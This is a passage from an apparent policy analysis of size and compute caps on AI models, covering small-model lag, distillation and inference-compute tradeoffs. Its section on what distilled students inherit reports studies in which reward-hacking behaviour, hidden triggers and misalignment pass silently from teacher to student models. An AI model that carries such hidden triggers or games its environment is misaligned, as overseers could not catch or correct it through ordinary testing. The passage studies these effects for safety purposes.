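The best models under the 40-billion limit were therefore 68 points behind the frontier. Raschka's dates allow a rough conversion into months. Claude Fable 5 had reached at least 323 by about 9 June, so the frontier had passed 300 by then, and the small models were at least six months behind. The frontier rose by 32 to 45 points between June and December. If it rose at the same pace before June, a 68-point gap equals nine to twelve months. Either way, the lag is in the range Epoch found in 2025, so over 16 months the small models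 did not catch up or clearly fall further behind.

Some of these models might not fit on one card in the form that was tested. Qwen4 35B A3B scored 300 at its highest reasoning setting, but under Epoch's assumptions a 32-gigabyte card could not hold both the model and the intermediate results of a 20,000-token answer.

The two K2 Horizon models show the effect of size more clearly, because the same developer, the Institute of Foundation Models, built both. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one, a gap equal to two to three months of frontier progress at the 2026 pace. The smaller model also slightly outscored Gemma 4 31B, which Google had released in April with more than four times the parameters. On some tasks, reducing a model's size lowers performance much more. Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line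 tasks, while the 12-billion-parameter version completed 18.2%, according to Towards AI's *TAI #208*.

Differences of a few points mean little. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306 and K2 Horizon 7B at 263, seven points higher than in December. The models hadn't changed, so the company presumably refitted the index.

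### What a lag in months leaves out

Two models with the same overall score can be good at different things. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April, eight months after GPT-5's release, that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning, with 42 on the Intelligence Index. The small model led by 55 to 46 on agentic work (multi-step tasks with software tools). But on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers, it scored −42 against GPT-5's −10. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Measurements of storage capacity suggest that small models would have this weakness, and Artificial Analysis noted that more reasoning could not make up for it.

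A lag also becomes unreliable when models approach the top of a test. EXAONE's 82% on MMLU-Pro put it about seven months behind in July 2025. A score of 85% would have put it less than four months behind, because the leading models' scores were so close together. Testers replace such tests with harder ones, and gaps that had almost vanished can then reappear. In August 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). By September Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped from 53 to 36, while the new leaders scored 53.

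Practitioners don't always treat models with matching index scores as equally capable. In a 2026 conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, in late 2027. Judged by the index, Qwen 3.8 27B almost fulfilled that prediction in August 2026. Either the prediction was very cautious or the index misses much of what makes GLM-5.2 useful.

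The index may be misleading because developers can train models specifically for well-known tests. Epoch warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned this way, so their lag on real work may be longer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly noted in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble public tests. The open-weight model Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work at their research firm, SemiAnalysis. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

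Even an accurate lag can hide a growing difference in capability. If the frontier improves steadily, then

capability gap = lag × rate of frontier progress.

Epoch AI found that frontier models had gained 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals a gap of 3.5 points at 6 points a year and 8.2 points at 14. If progress speeds up, a capped model could therefore stay the same number of months behind the frontier while the gap in capability grows.

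The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In the METR data that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used, that length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind, which means closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long.

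The same calculation for a lag of six to twelve months gives a factor of 2.1 to 4.5. When frontier models can do a 12-hour task, a model that fits on one card would be able to do a task of roughly three to six hours. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be 4 to 16. These estimates assume that small models trail by as much on long tasks as on exams, which nobody has measured directly.

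### Very large open models

Reports that open models are only a few months behind usually refer to much larger models than these. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, was 177 days behind. Willison (2026) gave the size of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as 2.8 trillion parameters, which is 70 times the limit for an RTX 5090. The lag of these larger models reflects their developers' money, chips and methods, and doesn't measure the effect of a size ceiling.

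Comparing large and small open models helps separate the effect of size from other causes, because their developers can draw on much the same published research. If the best large open model is three months behind the frontier and the best small ones are at least six months behind, then three months or more of the small models' lag probably comes from size. The estimate is rough because different companies built the models.

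Reported lags can also change from week to week. The open-weight lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

Epoch AI's index gives a similar average lag for open models of any size. This average was three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025, and four months, or 8 points, for the first part of 2026. The lag varies by skill, and in October 2026 Epoch put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

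### Cheaper tiers

Companies with closed models also sell cheaper versions alongside their best ones. Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Intelligence Index in September, so buyers of the cheaper model were only a couple of months behind the leading models.

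Other cheap tiers have been further behind. Epoch's index put GPT-5.4 mini at 148.7 and GPT-5.4 nano at 146.2 in March 2026, when the full GPT-5.4 scored 156.1. Seven months before mini came out, GPT-5 had reached 150, and eleven months before nano came out, OpenAI's o3 had reached 147. The scores are uncertain by several points, but these lags are similar to those of models that fit on a graphics card.

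Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large these models are, and price is a weak proxy for size. A model can be cheap because it is small, but also because it runs on newer chips, gives shorter answers or is sold at a lower profit margin.

The cost of any fixed level of capability is falling quickly. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated a fall of five- to tenfold a year, due to cheaper hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. Mozilla found that the list price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, from 2023, had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Mozilla's figure may be lower partly because it tracked a single level of capability that is now very old.

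A low price therefore gives a capped developer little lasting protection from rivals. The developer has to compete with their cheap models as well as their best ones, and a rival with a large model can use it to train a small one.

### What buyers pay for

Many buyers use models weaker than the strongest available. Mozilla reported that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, were open-weight. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, only 17% named inadequate performance as a problem with open models, fewer than named computing costs, security or maintenance. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most buyers.

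Buyers spend far more on closed models than on open ones. Mozilla estimated that open models account for about a third of usage but only 4% of revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earn about 12 times as much per unit of use. Some of that premium buys no extra measured capability. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* cites a Linux Foundation analysis in which closed models cost about six times as much per call at comparable performance. It also cites a study estimating that buyers forgo $24.8 billion a year in savings. Buyers may be paying for reliability, support and convenience, or for abilities that the tests miss. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since May 2025, when it made its coding agent generally available.

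None of these figures isolates size, because open models include some of the largest in existence. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, approached the question through theory. In their model, each buyer has a minimum quality and will pay for a model only if it meets that minimum. The highest price that a model of quality q can command is proportional to

f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ,

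where γ describes how quickly the value of extra quality runs out. At γ = −1 the price rises in a straight line with quality, and at γ = 0 it rises only with the logarithm.

They then found that a value of about −0.77, close to the straight line, would make the industry's growing spending on training profitable. At that value, when quality is high, a developer whose model is half as good as another can charge a little under 60% as much. A capped developer would keep the buyers with modest needs but lose the others, no matter how little it charged.

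The estimate shows what AI companies would have to believe to justify their spending, and those beliefs could be wrong. Hao and Merrill also assumed a single seller. If there were several, a buyer could choose the cheapest model that met their minimum requirements, which would help a capped developer if its model met them and cost less to run.

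## Small models taught by large ones

A developer who keeps a model small can still train it on the output of a larger one. In this method, called distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. Google, for example, used it for its Gemma models. The six-month or longer lag of small models therefore already reflects some help from larger ones, and would probably be longer without it.

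### What a teacher adds to the text

Take the passage "The ship sailed slowly into the" again. In ordinary training the model sees one next word, "harbor", and learns to make it more probable. A teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 0.50 for "harbor", 0.20 for "port", 0.10 for "bay" and 0.05 for "fog". The student adjusts its own probabilities towards the whole list by minimizing

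−Σ p_T(a) × ln p_S(a),

where the sum runs over all tokens a, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Ordinary training is the special case in which p_T is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. To learn the same proportions from raw text, the student would have to meet many similar passages with different endings.

This method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely provide in full. A simpler method is to train the student on the teacher's written solutions to a set of problems, as ordinary text. If the teacher is a reasoning model, its solutions also include false starts, checks and corrections, which textbooks usually leave out. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates what such answers convey into reasoning patterns and domain knowledge. The student still needs enough parameters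 to store the knowledge.

In a third variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so the training corrects the student's own mistakes.

### A scaling law for students

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the most thorough study of the first method. The team trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. One set of runs held the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and amount of training text within fixed compute budgets. Another held the student fixed and varied the teacher in the same way. A third paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, on text the teachers had not seen.

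The teacher's size and training text turned out to matter only through the teacher's loss, L_T. Across 697 runs, they fitted the student's loss as

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

N and D are the student's parameters and tokens, and L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens. Everything after the first L_T measures the student's failure to copy its teacher. With a weak teacher, the square bracket makes that failure almost zero, so the student ends up about as bad as the teacher. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but the failure grows. Past some point the failure grows faster than L_T falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

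The published constants are A = 2243, B = 24181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637, γ = 0.764, c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, f₁ = 0.090 and d₁ = 1.315. Consider a student with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters. The paper's separate formula for ordinary training gives L₀ = 2.375 and L_T = 2.004, so

L_S = 2.004 + 0.170 × 0.712 × 2.257 = 2.277.

The teacher has lowered the student's loss by about 0.10 nats. The table repeats the calculation for other teachers, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and for a student trained on much more text.

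| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss, 20 billion tokens | Student's loss, 512 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 2.37 | 2.16 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.33 | 2.26 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| About 38 billion | 1.80 | 2.26 | 2.18 |

With little text, every teacher here helps. With 512 billion tokens the best of them gains the student only 0.01 nats, and the largest leaves it worse off than no teacher at all. (The largest is an extrapolation, at three times the size of any model in the study.)

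These figures also leave out the teacher's compute. Training the student on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, but running the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher over the same text takes another 3.1 × 10^20. A developer who used all of that compute for ordinary training could train the student on 72 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.26, slightly better than the distilled student's 2.28. Training the teacher takes about 7 × 10^21 operations, sixty times as many as the student's own training.

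Busbridge and colleagues concluded that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's compute or text stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training produces a better student for the same total compute, except at very large budgets, where the results converge. If the compute budget has to cover running the teacher, a smaller teacher trained on far more text is a better choice.

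Distillation changes how a student learns, but not what a network of its size can represent. The study found that with unlimited text, the best possible teacher brings a student to the same loss as ordinary training. For a model at the eight-billion-parameter ceiling trained on 15 trillion tokens, the study's formulas give a loss of 1.84 nats with or without the best teacher. That token count is thirty times the longest run in the study, so the exact match is unreliable. Still, a teacher is unlikely to close much of the loss gap for a developer who already has plenty of text.

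One explanation for the capacity gap, where a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, uses a simplified model in which the teacher has a limited total weight to spread over the patterns it learns. A larger teacher covers more patterns, including some the student cannot represent, so it puts less weight on those the student could have copied. A teacher of fixed size can also become too strong for the student by training on more data.

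Three papers from 2026 report similar limits in other forms of distillation. In *FutureMind*, a seven-billion-parameter student averaged 44.4% on one measure of accuracy with a 72-billion-parameter teacher and 46.8% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* found that a 0.6-billion-parameter student got the most useful training signal from a copy of itself that had been shown correct solutions. A 1.7-billion-parameter student could make better use of an eight-billion-parameter teacher, at least on one of the two tests. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* also describes a limit on how much a stronger teacher helps, and cites work by Lu and Liu in which gains from stronger teachers leveled off or reversed during pretraining. A capped developer therefore can't count on its students improving as fast as the best available teacher does.

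### DeepSeek's students

Distillation has improved reasoning much more than it has reduced prediction loss. The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, to a model with 671 billion parameters. For mathematics and code, the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. Training raised the first version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives.

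DeepSeek then trained six smaller, existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 of R1's responses. These models learned only from R1's written text, which is why the newsletter Ahead of AI called the method "not distillation in the traditional sense".

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason as well without a teacher. It applied RL directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it had used for one of the students. That version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The student scored 72.6% on the same test and 94.3% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, according to *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B*, a page by the hosting company DeepInfra. DeepSeek concluded that the reasoning patterns discovered by larger models were crucial.

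The comparison doesn't count R1's training as part of the student's, and a longer or better RL run might have narrowed the gap. But distillation can work with very little data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on R1's solutions to 920 past AIME problems, which then beat models trained by direct RL on far more data. So few examples can't have taught the model much mathematics. It probably already had most of the knowledge and learned from R1 how to use it.

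A model with 32 billion parameters was large enough to learn skills of this kind from a teacher, although it had trouble discovering them on its own. The ceiling therefore restricts a developer less if they have access to a good teacher. It is also a weaker safeguard if it was meant to work by keeping small models from discovering search and planning on their own.

### Capability per parameter

Small models have also improved through better data, better training methods and other changes. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the combined effect. They estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's test scores, then divided that by the model's actual parameter count to get its "capability density". Among the best open models, density was doubling roughly every three months. If that continued, a year of progress under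 a fixed size cap would improve models as much as a more than tenfold increase in parameters.

K2 Horizon 7B narrowly outperforms the older Gemma 4 31B, which fits the trend. It is less than a quarter of the size and came out about seven months later, equivalent to halving the size every 3.3 months. One pair of models from different developers proves little, though, and there are several reasons to doubt that density measures how much is lost under a cap.

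The estimate depends on the reference models, which were small, so judging a strong model means extrapolating far beyond them. Near the top of a test, even a huge increase in size adds little to the score, so one extra point can look like a doubling of density. Developers can also train on material that resembles the tests.

Density also can't rise at the same rate for everything a model does. A model's size limits how many facts it can store, and better training at a fixed size has improved exam scores far more than recall of obscure facts. A single density figure combines skills, which still have room to improve, with factual knowledge, which may not.

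As with better algorithms in general, rivals can use the same improvements in larger models. So even if density doubled every three months, a developer who alone was capped could stay just as far behind. The steady lag of small models in 2025 and 2026 looks much like that. Rising density would matter more if every developer were capped, but the trend might not continue then, because it comes from years when small models could learn from ever larger ones.

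### When the teacher is above the ceiling

A universal ceiling would stop the supply of new, stronger teachers. Models already released could still teach, unless the rule also banned their use, and would help capped models approach the level of the last uncapped generation. After that, capped models would have to learn from each other. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student larger than its teacher can overtake it, but only when trained on a limited amount of text. With enough text, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

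Developers could still use RL to discover new reasoning methods in models under the cap, and then teach those methods to other models. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment suggests that this would be slower. It is hard to say how much slower, because RL methods have improved since January 2025.

Any limit on compute would have to specify whether a student model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher. If it does, a developer gains nothing by training a teacher for one student, since ordinary training makes better use of the same compute. If it doesn't, the developer can use a lot of compute to train a teacher and pass much of the benefit to a student that officially complies.

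A developer that voluntarily caps its models could train a large teacher privately and release only the student, but then it would have built the kind of model it meant to avoid. Otherwise it depends on rivals' models as teachers. With open-weight models, it has full access to the output probabilities. Closed models provide mostly text, often with the reasoning hidden or summarized, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using that text to build competing models. A rival can also raise its price, block the developer's account or stop publishing weights. Even with access, there is some delay, because the student's training can start only after the teacher is available.

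### The accusations of September 2026

In a joint advisory published in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly collected billions of tokens through millions of requests, using resellers and proxies to evade geographic restrictions and terms of use. According to the advisory, DeepSeek targeted reasoning abilities to train R1 and its predecessor V3. If so, the small models trained on R1's outputs also learned partly, though indirectly, from American models.

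The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to the unauthorized access and the scale. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said it significantly shortened development and reduced its cost.

It is unclear how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the U.S. agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's separate disclosures about seven Chinese labs measured distillation's role in the country's AI sector overall.

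The volume of the disputed data doesn't show how much it improved the companies' models. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, so the companies must have got most of their models' general knowledge elsewhere. But a few billion tokens can make a large difference to reasoning. DeepSeek taught its own student models with 800,000 responses, or only four billion tokens if we assume 5,000 per response. To measure the effect of the disputed data, someone would have to train the same model with and without it, and nobody has published such a test.

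Even if distillation was as central as the agencies alleged, we can learn little about small models from the case. Some of the accused companies' best models have more than a trillion parameters, so these companies combined distillation with large size, which a developer under a size cap could not do.

### What the student inherits

A student might also acquire the properties that the ceiling was meant to prevent, most directly from the text it trains on. R1's solutions contain plans, checks and changes of approach, and developers train students on them to pass these on. About a million parameters were enough for the Sokoban networks to plan on one puzzle. If large models discover such methods more easily than small ones, distillation removes one obstacle that might have kept a small model from learning them.

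In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a less obvious route, which they called "subliminal learning". They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model but failed when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation. If two models start with the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's outputs on any subject tends to move its parameters towards the other's.

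Dubiński and colleagues found that more complicated traits can pass in this way. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model could win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of these prompts and for none containing a man's name. Hidden triggers like this are especially worrying because ordinary testing could easily miss them.

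Harmful behavior can also pass through on-policy distillation. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give bad advice, then had them score students' answers to harmless prompts. The students became misaligned even though they had written all the text themselves. The effect was stronger than when students trained on the teacher's own answers. A well-behaved teacher could also restore good behavior in a misaligned student.

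Some researchers consider the hidden channel fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving its original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect without LoRA in a model with 160 million parameters, so LoRA isn't necessary, though the effect may still be unreliable in larger models.

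All the experiments with hacking, triggers and bad advice used a teacher and student from the same base model. Under a size ceiling, the teacher would normally be a different, larger model, and the evidence for that case conflicts. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share their initial parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass from an OLMo model to a Qwen model.

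Tang and colleagues found mostly weak transfer between models of different sizes and designs. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. Between Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it happened in 18% of runs, with a median gain of 1.9 points. When they used the teacher's probabilities, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The smallest model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them.

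That last result is mildly reassuring for a ceiling, since the small model would be the student. But it comes from one preference and a very small model, and isn't direct evidence about a tendency to deceive or seek power. A student made by cutting parts out of its teacher would share many of the teacher's parameters, so the stronger results might apply to it.

A student model may also fail to inherit its teacher's good behavior. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can perform well even when its predictions differ substantially from its teacher's, and that distillation can change social biases in ways that ordinary scores don't show. A developer therefore has to test the student's safety separately, even if the teacher behaved well.

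Removing suspicious text from the training data isn't enough to keep a student from picking up a teacher's trait if number sequences and token probabilities can carry it. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. They concluded that a developer needs to examine a teacher's training data as well as its behavior. A capped developer that learns from a rival's closed model can't see that training data.

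## Whether longer reasoning makes up for a smaller model

A developer under a cap can also let its model write more before answering. Each token takes one pass through the network, so a model that reasons for thousands of tokens does thousands of times more computation than one that answers immediately. Limits on size or training compute don't restrict this computation, which is called inference compute.

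The two gpt-oss models are a good pair for testing how far longer reasoning makes up for a smaller model, because OpenAI released them together and trained both to reason at low, medium or high effort. The larger one used about nine times as much training compute. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists their scores at each setting. The exam scores given here are from runs without tools such as web search.

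| Test (score in %) | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
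| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

With long reasoning, the small model scores far higher in mathematics than the large model does at low effort, but it writes more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. On MMLU, it scores just below the large model at low effort. On HealthBench, long reasoning closes only a sixth of the gap between the two models' low-effort scores. OpenAI attributed the small model's weakness on knowledge-heavy tests such as GPQA to its size.

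A competitor can also let its larger model reason for longer, so it is fairer to compare both models at high effort. The gap between them then shrinks to about one point on AIME, where both score near the maximum, and two points on SWE-bench Verified. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the gap is wider than at low effort.

### Gains per token

To study whether longer reasoning undermines limits on training compute, Ruiloba Portilla measured how much a larger and a smaller model gained from each tenfold increase in tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests how well models talk with customers and use software tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggested that larger models make better use of extra reasoning on harder and longer tasks.

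The SciCode figure is fragile. LLMBase's *gpt-oss-20B (high) vs gpt-oss-20B (low)* appears to list the same underlying scores for the small model, and Design for Online's *OpenAI* gives the large model's scores at high effort.

| Test (score in %) | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 89.3 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.2 | 77.7 | 87.8 |
| tau2-bench | 50.3 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
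| GPQA Diamond | 61.1 | 68.8 | 78.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 57.8 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 4.3 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1 | 9.8 | 18.5 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 31.0 | 34.3 | 50.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.8 | 74.8 | 80.8 |
| SciCode | 34.0 | 34.4 | 38.9 |

The small model gained only 0.4 points on SciCode. If both models' token use grew by a similar factor, the large one gained about two points. Because these gains are so small, the fivefold ratio is sensitive to slight changes in them. If the small model had gained 0.9 points, the ratio would have been little more than two.

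OpenAI's own scores don't clearly support the explanation about harder tasks either. The large model gained more on Humanity's Last Exam, but on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, the small model gained 23 points and the large one 14.5. The small model's AIME score at low effort also differs between the two sets of results (37.1% and 62.3%), so any estimate of its gain there is rough.

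### An exchange rate between training and reasoning

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson studied several ways of trading training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut training compute by about a factor of ten. The developer would then need roughly ten to a hundred times more compute for inference.

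Ruiloba Portilla checked this against GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,300 tokens over the whole test, while models trained with a tenth of that compute used 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its own figures give a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders, which is near the low end of the 2023 range. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the models answered each one once, those trained with more compute used about 560 tokens per question and those trained with less used about 8,100.

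Counting tokens overstates the extra computation, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. Under compute-optimal training, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating 14.4 times the tokens would take only 4.6 times the operations. The gpt-oss models are closer in active parameters (3.6 and 5.1 billion), so for them it would take about ten times the operations.

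The exchange rate is a rough average. Each figure comes from the ten best-scoring models in a band of token use, and those models differ in developer, age and training method. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many: AI and Increasing Returns*, extra reasoning can also replace training compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off as token use rose in every period studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token count.

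The gpt-oss models seem to fall outside that span on recent tests. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-20b* gives the small model a score of 9 on the current Intelligence Index at high effort and an estimated 10 at low effort, so longer reasoning doesn't raise its score. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, the large model scores 12, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, scores 38 with about 1.5 times as many tokens per task.

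### Where longer reasoning stops helping

The most thorough study of these limits comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five tests and let them submit any number of answers. They also used earlier data from two hacking tests.

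Raising the token budget from one million to ten million added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the study used only twelve of them. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also rose by about 12 points as the budget grew from 64,000 to five million tokens. HealthBench scores rose by 0.3 points when the budget grew more than 600-fold. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software test, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. Scores on Terminal-Bench and on short hacking challenges were still rising for every model at the largest budget.

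A weaker model may stop improving sooner as its token budget grows. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to reach the limit of its ability, and the much newer Mythos Preview leveled off only after completing most of the steps. These models differ in generation as well as size, so the comparison is indirect. But if capped models behave like older ones, they will fall further behind as everyone's token budgets grow.

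More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 0.426 at low reasoning effort to 0.459 at medium, then fell to 0.435 at high, where it raised more false alarms. The small model scored 0.334 at medium. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), both models judged software tests less accurately the longer they reasoned.

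Longer reasoning seems to help mainly on questions that are hard but still within the model's ability. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that high reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of its puzzles that people found hardest, but didn't significantly help on the easiest third.

### Many attempts and a checker

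A developer can also spend inference compute on many separate attempts and keep one that passes a check. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Repeated attempts suit formal proofs and code that must pass a set of tests. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a developer could cut training compute by a factor of a thousand by using a million times more compute for inference.

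Without a checker, someone still has to pick the right answer out of the pile. Taking the most common one fails if the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and more attempts only make the wrong choice more certain. An imperfect checker has a similar problem. If it accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

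p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 51% chance of being right, however many attempts the model makes. Medical advice, forecasts and policy analysis rarely have a checker that accurate.

In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right and by 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user without a checker, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, and such a user wouldn't know which one to choose.

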